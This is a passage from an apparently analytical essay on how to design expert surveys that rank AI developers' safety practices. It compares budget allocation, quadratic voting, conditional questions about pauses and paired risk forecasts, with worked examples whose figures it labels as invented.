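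Uuk and colleagues did ask for a combination, which gave experts a chance to think about how the measures fit together. But they counted each measure separately, and the ten most-picked measures may not be a combination that any expert chose. There are more than eight million ways to pick ten measures from 27, so 76 experts are too few to show which combination is most popular. Their answers can show which pairs of measures experts tend to pick together, and researchers could publish the count for each pair without asking more questions.

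Best-worst scaling has trouble with overlapping practices too. The formula assumes that a new practice takes picks from all the others in proportion to their popularity. Suppose we replace risk assessment in the first set with audits by a government agency, which experts see as equivalent to the audits already there. The exponentials are now 4, 3, 3 and 1, so the model predicts that 6 in 11 experts (55%) will pick one of the two kinds of audit. But experts who regard them as a single practice would choose as if the set contained only audits, evaluations and red teaming, so 3 in 8 (38%) would pick an audit.

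Survey designers can avoid much of this by combining such practices into single options. One option could be "capability evaluations, checked by an outside auditor" and another "capability evaluations without an outside check". Respondents would then choose between things a lab could actually do, and comparing the two options would show how much experts think the auditor adds. A conjoint experiment can test more combinations but needs many more answers.

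## Dividing a fixed budget among practices

In a budget allocation question, respondents divide a fixed amount of money, time or points among several options. An expert who gives 40 of 100 staff-months to security has 60 left for everything else. Unlike best-worst scaling, this format can also reflect how much each practice requires, provided respondents are dividing a resource that the practices use up.

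Points are the simplest thing to divide. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining several statistics into one index, describes this kind of budget allocation, in which experts assign weights to the indicators. But no practice requires a set number of points, so if an expert gives audits 30 points out of 100, we can't tell whether they think audits are important, expensive or neglected.

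Real resources are easier to interpret, but each of them suits some practices better than others:

| What respondents divide | Practices it suits | Practices it treats badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff-months | Security, incident reporting | Pausing development, which needs few staff |
| Computing time | Capability evaluations, monitoring | Whistleblower protection, which needs none |
| Weeks of delay | Audits, staged release | Emergency plans, which delay nothing |

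An expert who strongly favours pauses might give them no staff-months, because pausing takes hardly any staff time. A survey could convert everything into money, but few experts know what a month's delay costs a lab. It's probably better to choose the resource that is scarce and leave out practices that hardly use it.

The usual summary is the average amount each practice receives. If five experts give audits 0, 10, 15, 20 and 80 months, the average is 25, though four of the five gave less than that. The median, 15, describes the group better, but the medians for all the practices may not add up to the budget. A survey report should include both, along with the share of experts who gave each practice nothing.

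### A hundred staff-months

Suppose a developer has 100 extra staff-months to divide among five practices, and each additional month spent on a practice achieves less than the one before. A simple formula with this property is

benefit = M × x / (x + h)

Here x is the number of months spent on the practice, M is the most it could ever achieve (in units of risk removed), and h is the number of months needed to achieve half of that. A practice with a high h is expensive. The developer has already spent eight months on an emergency plan and nothing on the other four practices. All the figures are invented:

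| Practice | M | h | Gain from the first extra month | Best number of extra months | Gain from the last of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security | 160 | 40 | 3.9 | 40 | 1.01 |
| Capability evaluations | 125 | 20 | 6.0 | 30 | 1.02 |
| Outside audits | 90 | 10 | 8.2 | 20 | 1.03 |
| Incident reporting | 45 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 | 1.07 |
| Emergency plan | 20 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | none |

In the best division, the last month spent on each practice achieves about one unit. Moving a month from security to audits would then lose 1.01 units and gain 0.97. If the last month on audits instead achieved three units and the last month on security one, the developer could gain about two units by moving a month from security to audits. It should keep moving months until the last month on each practice achieves about the same amount.

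Calculus gives the same answer. After x months, a practice gains M × h / (x + h)² units per extra month. Setting this equal to a common value λ gives

x = √(M × h / λ) − h

With λ = 1, audits get √900 − 10 = 20 months. The correct λ makes the months for all practices add up to the budget.

The emergency plan gets nothing because it already provides 16 of its possible 20 units, and another month would add only 0.4. Every expert could strongly agree that labs should have such a plan and also be right to give it no more staff. The question therefore has to describe what the developer already does, because otherwise one expert will imagine a lab with no plan and another will imagine a lab with a good one.

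The best division also depends on the size of the budget. With 10 months, it is about 4.2 for audits, 3.7 for evaluations and 2.1 for incident reporting. Security gets the most from a 100-month budget but nothing from this one, because its first month would achieve less than the months spent on the other three. Experts who agree about everything else could therefore give different priorities if a survey question mentions "a small team" without saying how small.

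The formula doesn't suit every practice. Half an audit may be worth nothing, and a lab may need several people before it can run any useful evaluations. When a practice has a minimum cost like this, the developer should compare spending at least that much with spending nothing, and the question should include the minimum.

### Quadratic voting

If each point buys one vote, the last point given to a practice counts as much as the first, so an expert who wants to help the most important practice as much as possible should give it every point. Quadratic voting avoids this by making each extra vote for a practice cost more than the one before. Casting v votes for a practice costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. With 100 credits, a respondent can cast ten votes for one practice or five votes for each of four.

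Suppose an expert cares four times as much about audits as about incident reporting, and twice as much about evaluations and security:

| Practice | Relative importance | Votes | Cost in credits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside audits | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| Capability evaluations | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Security | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Incident reporting | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | 18 | 100 |

The expert's votes are proportional to each practice's importance. The eighth vote for audits costs 15 credits (64 − 49), the fourth for evaluations costs 7 and the second for incident reporting costs 3, so the cost of the last vote for each practice is roughly proportional to how much the expert cares about it. The rule is the same as for staff-months, but applied to credits.

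The credits still don't reflect what a practice costs a lab. Five votes use 25 credits whether they are for a year-long pause or an emergency plan. Quadratic voting measures how strongly someone supports each practice compared with the others on the list, so a regulator would need separate information about costs.

Two large experiments with the American public have compared quadratic voting with Likert items. In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) asked registered voters about ten policies, such as raising the minimum wage. They randomly assigned people to a seven-point scale (1,095 respondents), quadratic voting with 100 credits (1,048), or both in turn (1,055). Among those who did both, 13.1% took a strong position on at least eight policies when using the scale, compared with 7.2% when using credits. People using credits took about 30 seconds longer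 and revised their answers five times on average, compared with once on the scale.

These differences suggest that people answered more carefully when they had a budget, though they must have made some of the revisions just to stay within it. Requests for information on how to act on the issue are better evidence. Of the strongly positive answers on the Likert scale, 42% came with such a request, and the overall figure for strongly positive quadratic votes was almost the same. But within this group, which the Likert scale had treated as one category, requests were more common among people who had cast four or more votes than among those who had cast three.

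Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, tested this against behaviour that takes money or effort. They randomly assigned 3,551 Americans to answer Likert items, Likert items followed by a question on how important each issue was to them personally, or a survey using quadratic voting. Respondents then decided how much of a possible $100 lottery prize to donate to groups campaigning on guns or immigration. Four months later, some could also write to senators about abortion and the minimum wage.

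Quadratic votes predicted the donations significantly better than Likert answers did. On the four later measures, quadratic votes were at least twice as strongly related to behaviour as Likert answers were. Adding the importance question to the Likert items strengthened their relationship to behaviour by at most half. The later samples were too small to establish that quadratic votes predicted behaviour better than Likert items with the importance question added.

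One issue in the study produced a ceiling much like the one in surveys of AI experts. Most people strongly supported equal pay for women and men, so the Likert answers hardly varied. With quadratic voting, the share of women among respondents rose steadily with the number of votes they gave to equal pay, so the budget separated people who had more at stake from people who simply agreed.

Both experiments used heated political issues, where people may exaggerate their views to match their party's. Cavaillé and colleagues suggest that an importance question may be enough for less politicised subjects, which could include most AI safety practices. In their experiment, 6% of respondents dropped out of the quadratic voting group, compared with 1% in the other groups. Quarfoot and colleagues found similar completion rates (65% and 68%), but respondents rated the experience of quadratic voting slightly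 lower, at 7.9 out of 10 compared with 8.5.

Crowd Dynamics Lab's *In a nutshell* (2022) describes experiments in which quadratic votes matched people's later donation choices better than Likert answers did. It isn't clear whether this is mainly because of the fixed budget or the rising price of each extra vote. In a follow-up, a budget with a constant price per vote did not do significantly better than Likert items, and neither did rising prices without a budget. The lab calls these results preliminary, and a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the methods are equally good. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about asking experts to divide 100 points. If respondents divide staff-months instead, they can at least consider each practice's diminishing returns.

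### Where budget answers go wrong

Budget questions take effort to answer. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) reviews research on participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, and concludes that simpler formats are less demanding but capture coarser preferences. In *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (2024), voters who had to fit projects with stated costs into a budget took longer than those who just approved projects, though it was unclear whether more of them gave up. People may accept the extra work if they can express their preferences in more detail. In *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023), 75% of respondents preferred dividing points over ranking, and 19% preferred ranking.

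A long list makes the task harder. *Organize, Then Vote* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested quadratic voting with 6 and 24 options on 41 people in a laboratory. Some participants sorted the options into positive, neutral and negative groups before voting. They spent more time on each option and jumped around the list less than those who didn't sort. Each condition had only about ten people, so the study is more useful for design ideas than for measuring how much sorting helps.

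Respondents who find the task difficult may split the budget evenly. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, found that people dividing a scarce resource lean towards equal shares. In the staff-month example, giving each practice 20 months would remove 214.5 units of risk, or 88% of the best possible 245. That's a decent plan for a developer, but survey readers can't learn anything about priorities from it. Respondents can also concentrate on one or two issues, as they did in earlier research, cited by Quarfoot and colleagues, that used budgets with a constant price.

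Because respondents tend to split the budget equally, the results also depend on how the list is divided. If security is one of five practices, an even split gives it 20% of the budget. If the survey replaces it with "protect model weights", "vet staff" and "secure the network", an even split among the seven items gives those three a total of 43%. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found similar effects when people divided money among beneficiaries and chose things to consume.

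Later studies mostly support the finding for money. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, asked people at a college how to distribute financial aid among income groups. Williams (2020) reports a strong effect of grouping even when participants saw both ways of dividing the incomes. Zax, Bass and colleagues found no clear effect in three experiments where 300 participants chose sweets from bowls, but they questioned only that experimental set-up.

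According to Xing and colleagues, strong preferences can weaken the effect, so experts may be less vulnerable to it than the public. To check, a survey can list security as one item for half of the experts and as three items for the other half. If the second group allocates much more to security in total, the averages partly reflect how the list was divided.

Round numbers cause a smaller problem. Most people will probably answer in fives and tens, so an expert who thinks a practice deserves 3 months out of 100 may write 5 or 0. Rounding hardly matters for large shares, but a survey can't reliably rank practices that average 4 and 6 months. Quadratic voting has a similar problem because respondents want to use up leftover credits. Quarfoot and colleagues found surprisingly few people who cast no votes on an issue, and suspected that some had bought a single vote on something they didn't care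 about.

The most serious problem for experts is that many of them don't know the costs. A specialist in AI policy may have a good idea of what audits achieve but no idea how many months of staff time they take. The answers don't necessarily reveal this. Suppose one expert thinks 10 months of work on audits achieves half of the possible benefit, as in the example, while another thinks it takes 40. Using the formula, both would give audits exactly 20 months:

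√(90 × 10) − 10 = 20

√(90 × 40) − 40 = 20

The second expert thinks each month achieves less, but also that more useful work remains after the first few months. These two effects happen to cancel out, so both experts give the practice 20 months. A survey would record perfect agreement, even though the first expert expects 60 units of results from those months and the second expects 30.

A survey can reduce the problem by giving an estimated cost for each practice, preferably one from people who have done the work. If the estimates are uncertain, the survey could show some experts low figures and others high ones to see how much the answers depend on the estimates.

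### Rating importance and effort separately

An easier alternative is to ask one group how important each practice is, ask another how much effort it takes, and combine the answers. Respondents don't have to divide a budget, and each group can answer the question it knows most about.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a research and policy agenda, used this method. Researchers from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and RAND, a research organisation, led the work. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of proposed projects from 1 to 5. Seven other experts then rated the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted existing initiatives trying to do the same thing. The scores cover 68 projects.

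The researchers converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions of the ratings in the scoring guide. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Suppose a project scores 40 for importance and 4 for effort. Its cost-effectiveness is 10 if nobody else is working on it, but 2 if four efforts already exist. The formula assumes that all the efforts, including the new one, contribute equally.

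The two scores gave very different priorities:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Top ten by score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 | Importance |
| Confidential computing (protecting models and data while in use) | 42.73 | 0.02 | Importance |
| Ways to audit the security of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 | Both |
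| Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | 0.84 | Cost-effectiveness |
| Specifications for expert red teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 | Cost-effectiveness |
| Hub of security guidance and training materials | 8.75 | 2.29 | Cost-effectiveness |

Only one project, the auditing methods, is in the top ten on both scores. Two random lists of ten from the 68 projects would share one or two on average, so a high importance rating from experts is little help in predicting whether a project is also among the most cost-effective. The paper's text also puts the risk management framework in both top tens, but the framework ranks eleventh by importance score.

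The published list of cost-effective priorities leaves out auditing methods, the project with the second-highest score. Gekker and colleagues merged three projects on sharing information and avoided listing some projects twice, so auditing methods appear only on the importance list.

Importance had little influence on the cost-effectiveness scores. Among the 20 projects with published figures, the highest importance score is about five times the lowest. The formula divides importance by effort multiplied by existing efforts plus one. The published scores imply that this divisor is about 4 for the hub and roughly 2,000 for confidential computing. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how easy and neglected the projects are, and the hub ranks first despite having the lowest importance score of the 20.

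How the ratings are converted also affects the ranking. The published averages and standard deviations imply that nine people rated the deterrence strategy, giving it four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. Confidential computing got four 5s and seven 4s. Confidential computing averages higher on the original scale (4.36 to 4.00), but the conversion puts the deterrence strategy three places above it. If one more person had rated confidential computing 5 instead of 4, confidential computing would have come first.

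Counting a 5 as ten times a 4 is reasonable if the experts understood the ratings that way. It also addresses a weakness of ordinary scales, which treat the most important projects as only slightly better than good ones. But the results of a small workshop then depend heavily on who is willing to give the top rating. Publishing the rankings under both the weighted and ordinary scales would help.

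Irregular sells red teaming and audits, both of which did well in the scoring. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest, and independent reviewers checked the paper for signs of bias.

A cost-effectiveness score can't replace a budget question. In the staff-month example, dividing the most each practice can achieve by the staff time it needs (M / h) ranks the emergency plan first, at 10, and security last, at 4. But security should get the most staff, and the plan should get no additional staff. Allowing for existing work would correct the plan's rank, but a ratio only shows where to spend the first staff-month. To divide the other 99, we also need to know how quickly each practice's returns diminish.

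The 2025 survey by O'Brien and colleagues came closer to a budget question because its tractability question specified a sum ($10 million). But multiplying importance by tractability penalised research that needs more money. Controlling access to AI systems averaged 4.75 out of 5 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and confidential computing averaged 4.57 and 3.43. The 2026 agenda also found confidential computing important but hard to do. The product of the two ratings doesn't measure the harm that $10 million would prevent, because the importance question assumes a complete solution and the tractability question only measurable progress. Respondents also rated generously, since 52 of the 53 gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions.

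Both studies ranked priorities for research or for the field as a whole, not requirements for developers. A government would carry out a national deterrence strategy, for example, and a university could study how new abilities emerge in larger models. A regulator therefore can't use these rankings to decide whether to require audits before incident reporting.

None of the expert surveys by Schuett, Uuk, O'Brien, Saeri, Gekker and their colleagues asked respondents to divide a budget among developers' safety practices, although a less well-known survey may have. The 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues came closest by limiting respondents to ten picks, but the limit did not account for costs.

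## Asking under what conditions, and with what effect

An expert who divides staff-months among a lab's safety practices still has to guess what the lab's competitors are doing. A conditional question reduces the guesswork by stating a circumstance, which might be that rivals adopt the same practice, that a law requires it, or that a model has reached some level of ability. Some conditional questions ask whether respondents would then support the practice, and others ask them to forecast what it would achieve. The stated circumstance often removes a drawback, unlike a similar-looking "even if" clause, which adds one.

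### Why one expert can give two answers about a pause

Suppose an expert is considering whether lab A, a fairly careful company, should pause the development of its most advanced models. The expert scores the four possible outcomes, first by how good they are for the world and then by how good they are for lab A's business. The scores are invented:

| Who pauses | Score for the world | Score for lab A |
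| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A and its rivals | 8 | 6 |
| Only lab A | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rivals | 5 | 9 |
| Nobody | 4 | 4 |

If the rivals pause, a pause by lab A improves the outcome for the world from 5 to 8. If the rivals carry on, a pause by lab A lowers it from 4 to 2, because less careful companies take the lead. The expert can therefore favour a pause by all developers and oppose one by lab A alone without contradiction.

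The 2023 statement that labs should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities didn't specify what rivals would do. Two experts who agree on the score for each outcome could therefore answer differently. One imagines every lab pausing, compares a score of 8 for pausing with 4 for not pausing, and agrees with the statement, while the other imagines a single lab pausing, compares 2 with 4, and disagrees.

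Other respondents may weigh up how likely the rivals are to pause. If that probability is p, whatever lab A does, pausing is better for the world when

8p + 2(1 − p) > 5p + 4(1 − p)

which is true when p is above 0.4. The answers to an unconditional statement therefore depend partly on how much respondents trust the competition.

Suppose 90% of a panel would support a pause by everyone and 30% would support a pause by one lab. If a survey statement doesn't specify which, and two thirds of the panel assume it means everyone while the rest assume it means one lab, 70% will agree with it. A panel in which 70% support both kinds of pause would give the same result, but a lab considering pausing alone should draw very different conclusions from the two panels.

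The scores for lab A's business have a different pattern. Lab A does better than it otherwise would by continuing, whether or not its rivals pause, although it would prefer a pause by everyone to a pause by nobody. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI industry and reports that US labs and policymakers feared a unilateral slowdown would hand the lead to China. An employee answering for the company might want an enforceable rule, while one thinking about the world might only need to believe that the rivals will pause.

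Attitudes to risk change these scores. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that governments have more room to cooperate as they come to see uncontrolled AI as more harmful. If the expert lowers the world score by one point in every case where somebody keeps going, the required confidence in the rivals falls from 40% to 33%.

Some people in the field already distinguish between supporting a joint pause and supporting a unilateral one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a halt, but says it must cover all countries to be effective, since others would carry on if only the cautious stopped. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join.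 He replied "I think so", which doesn't commit him to pausing alone.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's safety policy now makes the same separation, listing what the company recommends for the whole industry separately from what it will do regardless of others. An earlier version presented some of the industry-wide recommendations as unilateral commitments. The July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A survey could make this separation by asking about each practice twice, once as a rule for all developers and once as something a single developer should do.

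### Turning obstacles into questions

At the workshop held during the 2023 survey, the participants named several circumstances worth asking about. One of them distinguished obstacles to working out the best practices from obstacles to spreading them. Schuett and colleagues recorded four examples of obstacles to spreading them, and each suggests a condition that a question could include:

| Obstacle named at the workshop | Circumstance to ask about |
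| --- | --- |
| Labs may give up profit for safety only if other labs do too | All other leading labs adopt the practice |
| A less responsible developer may get there first | The lab is at least a year ahead of its rivals |
| Cooperation between labs may break antitrust law | The competition authority has approved the cooperation |
| Lawsuits may use the risks a lab has identified as evidence against it | Courts can't use the lab's risk reports in this way |

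Antitrust worries may help explain why notifying other labs scored lowest of the 50 practices. A survey could test this by asking half the experts about notification with official approval and the other half about notification with no mention of approval.

Workshop participants also identified obstacles to working out the best practices, including different views on when AGI will arrive. Two experts may agree that labs need military-grade security once models reach a certain capability level, but disagree about whether labs need it this year. A survey question that specifies the capability level would show that they agree.

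"If rivals do the same" is still vague. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a domestic US pause may be enough in the short term if the country has a large lead, but that the pause must include China if the lead is small. The question should therefore state the size of the lead. It should also specify how cheating would be detected. In the pause that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses, both countries declare their computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it has lasted, the less time a country that secretly breaks the agreement needs to reach the frozen frontier. Experts who support a six-month pause may therefore reasonably reject a five-year one with the same inspections.

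A survey can also ask respondents to supply the condition themselves. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes asking lab employees whether they would sign a pledge to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees from each frontier lab signed too. For a survey of experts, the question could be how many of four rival labs would have to pause before the respondent would support a pause by the fifth. With 50 experts, the results might be:

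| Rivals that must pause | Experts who choose this number | Support if that many pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 | 30% |
| One | 3 | 36% |
| Two | 5 | 46% |
| Three | 9 | 64% |
| All four | 13 | 90% |
| Would never support it | 5 | |

Each expert answers once, but the answers show the level of support for every number of rivals that might pause. Here support exceeds half only when three of the four rivals pause, so an agreement between two labs would do little to persuade this panel.

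Laws are a more complicated condition because they change several things at once. A law binds competitors in the same country but not labs abroad, may permit cooperation that antitrust rules would otherwise prevent, and gives somebody the power to punish labs that ignore it. The question has to state how well the law works, as Uuk and colleagues did by assuming a capable regulator. Otherwise, respondents who expect weak enforcement may seem to oppose the practice itself.

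If the condition is a capability, someone has to decide when a model has reached it. OpenAI has pledged to pause development at the "critical" risk level in its safety policies. Fortune (2026) reported that several outside experts thought a recent episode might have crossed that threshold, while OpenAI hadn't confirmed whether it had. Experts could all support this pledge and still disagree about whether the company should be pausing now. A survey question can avoid some of this ambiguity by naming a test, a pass mark and the organisation that runs the test.

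Surveys could also ask what would have to be true before paused development resumes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests asking American and Chinese experts what the risks are and which methods would best address each one, as a step towards agreeing on sufficient conditions for continuing. According to the paper, many answers would probably be contradictory at present, but the survey could also uncover unexpected agreement across borders.

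### Forecasting harm under two scenarios

Knowing the conditions under which an expert supports a practice still doesn't tell us how much good they think it would do. Saeri and colleagues came closer in their Delphi study by asking experts for forecasts. For each AI risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic harm, included outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy.

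The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without additional AI-specific mitigations. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". The average probability of catastrophic harm fell by up to about ten percentage points:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
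| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | about 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | about 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | about 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | about 58% |

With mitigations, the number of risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to 5 out of 24, but the size of that drop depends on the threshold. All 24 risks stayed above 5%, so the count would not have changed with a 5% threshold. The fall in average severity, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale, is a better summary.

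Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons why the biggest risks fell furthest. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, mitigations may already be under way, or higher estimates may have more room to fall. Room to fall can't be the only reason, because competitive dynamics started lower than dangerous capabilities and fell by about as much. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for competitive dynamics under business as usual runs from 12.0% to 21.6%.

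The design also made some fall in the estimates likely, because the same experts judged both scenarios and an expert who thought mitigations were useless would have had to enter the same figures twice. The word "cost-effective" is another problem because respondents have to assume the efforts are worth their cost, and whether they are is one of the things a regulator would want to ask.

Saeri and colleagues presented the mitigations as an unspecified bundle, which is the bigger limitation for anyone choosing between practices. They kept the description short on purpose because they worried that details such as a percentage of GDP would anchor the answers, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. In the written comments, one expert on discrimination mentioned bias audits, diverse training data and human oversight, while one on toxic content mentioned safety filters,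 labels on synthetic media and pressure from advertisers. Audits could therefore account for almost all of the drop for dangerous capabilities, or none of it.

Naming the mitigations makes a forecast more useful. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

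The two safeguards together would therefore remove 0.85 of the 0.95 points that AI had added, or about 89%. These figures don't show which safeguard has the larger effect, so a survey should also ask for forecasts with each one alone.

### From two probabilities to a comparison

Suppose an expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe over five years at 10% if developers adopt none of four practices. The survey then asks for the risk with each practice alone, if everything else stays the same. It also provides an estimate of how many weeks each practice would delay AI development over the five years. All the figures are invented:

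| Practice | Risk with the practice | Fall in risk (points) | Delay (weeks) | Fall per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause if dangerous | 7.5% | 2.5 | 40 | 0.06 |
| Security | 8.8% | 1.2 | 6 | 0.20 |
| Outside audits | 9.2% | 0.8 | 8 | 0.10 |
| Incident reporting | 9.7% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |

The pause removes the most risk, and incident reporting removes the most per week. Neither order shows which practices are worth adopting, because that depends on how bad a week's delay is. If v is the reduction in risk that would just make up for a week's delay, a practice's net benefit is

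net benefit = fall in risk − v × weeks of delay

| Practice | Net benefit if v = 0.02 | Net benefit if v = 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause if dangerous | 1.70 | -1.50 |
| Security | 1.08 | 0.60 |
| Outside audits | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Incident reporting | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Someone who minds delay only a little ranks the pause first, and someone who minds it five times as much ranks the pause last, although both accept the same forecasts. The pause breaks even at v = 2.5 / 40, or about 0.06.

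The four practices' separate reductions in risk total 4.8 points, but their combined effect may differ. If each practice removes its own share of whatever risk remains, adopting all four lowers the risk from 10% to 5.9%, a fall of 4.1 points. Practices that depend on one another could instead lower the risk more together than separately. A survey can check by asking respondents to estimate the risk with all four practices, and then with all but one.

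The question also has to define the catastrophe narrowly. The 0.8-percentage-point fall in risk from audits would save an average of 8,000 lives if the catastrophe killed a million people, or $800 million if it cost $100 billion. At $10 million per life, the first benefit would be a hundred times larger than the second. The Delphi study counts both harms as catastrophic, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent.

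### Tiny probabilities and forecasts that nobody can score

Experts' estimates of rare disasters vary widely. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Estimates also depend on who is asked. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that biorisk experts gave a median estimate of 10.25% for the risk of a genetically engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of the population. That was near the 90th percentile of estimates from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts.

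When experts' risk estimates vary widely, the average effect of a safeguard can mostly reflect the highest estimates. If one expert thinks a safeguard halves a risk of 0.005% and another thinks it halves a risk of 1%, they agree about its proportional effect, but the second expert accounts for more than 99% of the average fall. Researchers can instead calculate the proportional fall for each expert and report the median, which here is 50%. Deciding whether a safeguard is worth its cost still requires an estimate of the absolute risk.

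Nobody can fully check such forecasts, because developers either adopt a practice or don't, and we see the results of only that choice. Even the forecast for that scenario is hard to test. If one expert gives a 12% chance of catastrophe and another gives 21.5%, five years without a catastrophe would favour the first expert's forecast by only 0.88 to 0.785, or about 1.12 to 1. This is a particular worry for the Delphi study, because Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

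One remedy is to ask about a nearer effect that researchers can measure. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to predict the results of a randomised trial testing whether AI helped novices complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed with only the internet and 27% with AI as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Virologists overestimated the most despite their knowledge of the field, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%.

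A survey on AI safety practices could similarly ask how many serious flaws outside auditors would find that a lab's own testers had missed, then compare the forecasts with real audits. This would test beliefs about what audits find, but not about how many catastrophes they prevent. Even accurate forecasts of audit results may not settle that second question. The respondents who predicted the trial best gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far from the whole group's 0.3%.

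### When the circumstance carries news

A world where audits are compulsory probably differs from today's in other ways. Governments might have passed the law after a serious accident, for example, and the accident would itself be a sign of danger. Suppose there is a 30% chance of such an accident, and that audits always cut the risk of a later catastrophe by a fifth:

| | Chance that audits become compulsory | Catastrophe risk without audits | Catastrophe risk with audits |
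| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After an accident | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| No accident | 10% | 5% | 4% |

In that case, most worlds with compulsory audits have had an accident. The overall risk is 13.3% in worlds with compulsory audits and 6.3% in worlds without them. An expert who correctly reports these two probabilities appears to think that audits double the risk, even though audits reduce it in every case.

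A better question states a cause for the law that is unrelated to the danger, so that respondents can hold everything else constant. For example, a survey could ask, "Suppose a court ruling unconnected with any accident makes audits compulsory next month. How would this change the risk?"

Sometimes a question is meant to measure how news would change respondents' forecasts. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that a repeat of the trial found a 25% success rate with AI and 5% without. The median outbreak forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The trial wouldn't cause any outbreaks, but respondents would learn from its result how capable AI had become.

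Respondents can also misjudge how far away a circumstance is. In the biosecurity survey, the median expert's forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected this after 2030, but the researchers then found that AI had already done it. By the experts' own reasoning, their 0.3% baseline was therefore out of date.

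### Judging whether an effect is worth its cost

Forecasting what a practice would do requires knowledge of AI, but deciding how much delay or expense to accept for it is a value judgement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) separates the two by asking what probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster economic growth. Experts on model evaluations have no special authority on that question, though a survey may still ask for their view.

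Asking people both how much risk they see and how much they would accept can show where they disagree. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that most national security professionals in a survey put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe at or above the highest chance they would accept for the sake of leading the world in AI. Someone who sees a 5% risk and tolerates 2% has more reason to support strict rules than someone who sees 10% and tolerates 15%, even though the second person is more pessimistic.

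For a single practice, the survey could ask each expert how much they expect it to reduce risk, and then the longest delay they would accept for that reduction. An expert who expects audits to remove 0.8 points of risk and would accept an eight-week delay for that has a v of 0.10. If another expert would also accept eight weeks but expects audits to remove only 0.2 points, the two agree on the policy but disagree about how much audits reduce risk and how much reduction justifies the delay. Evidence that audits remove only 0.2 points should change the first expert's mind about an eight-week delay, but not the second's.

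## Putting together a survey for a small panel of experts

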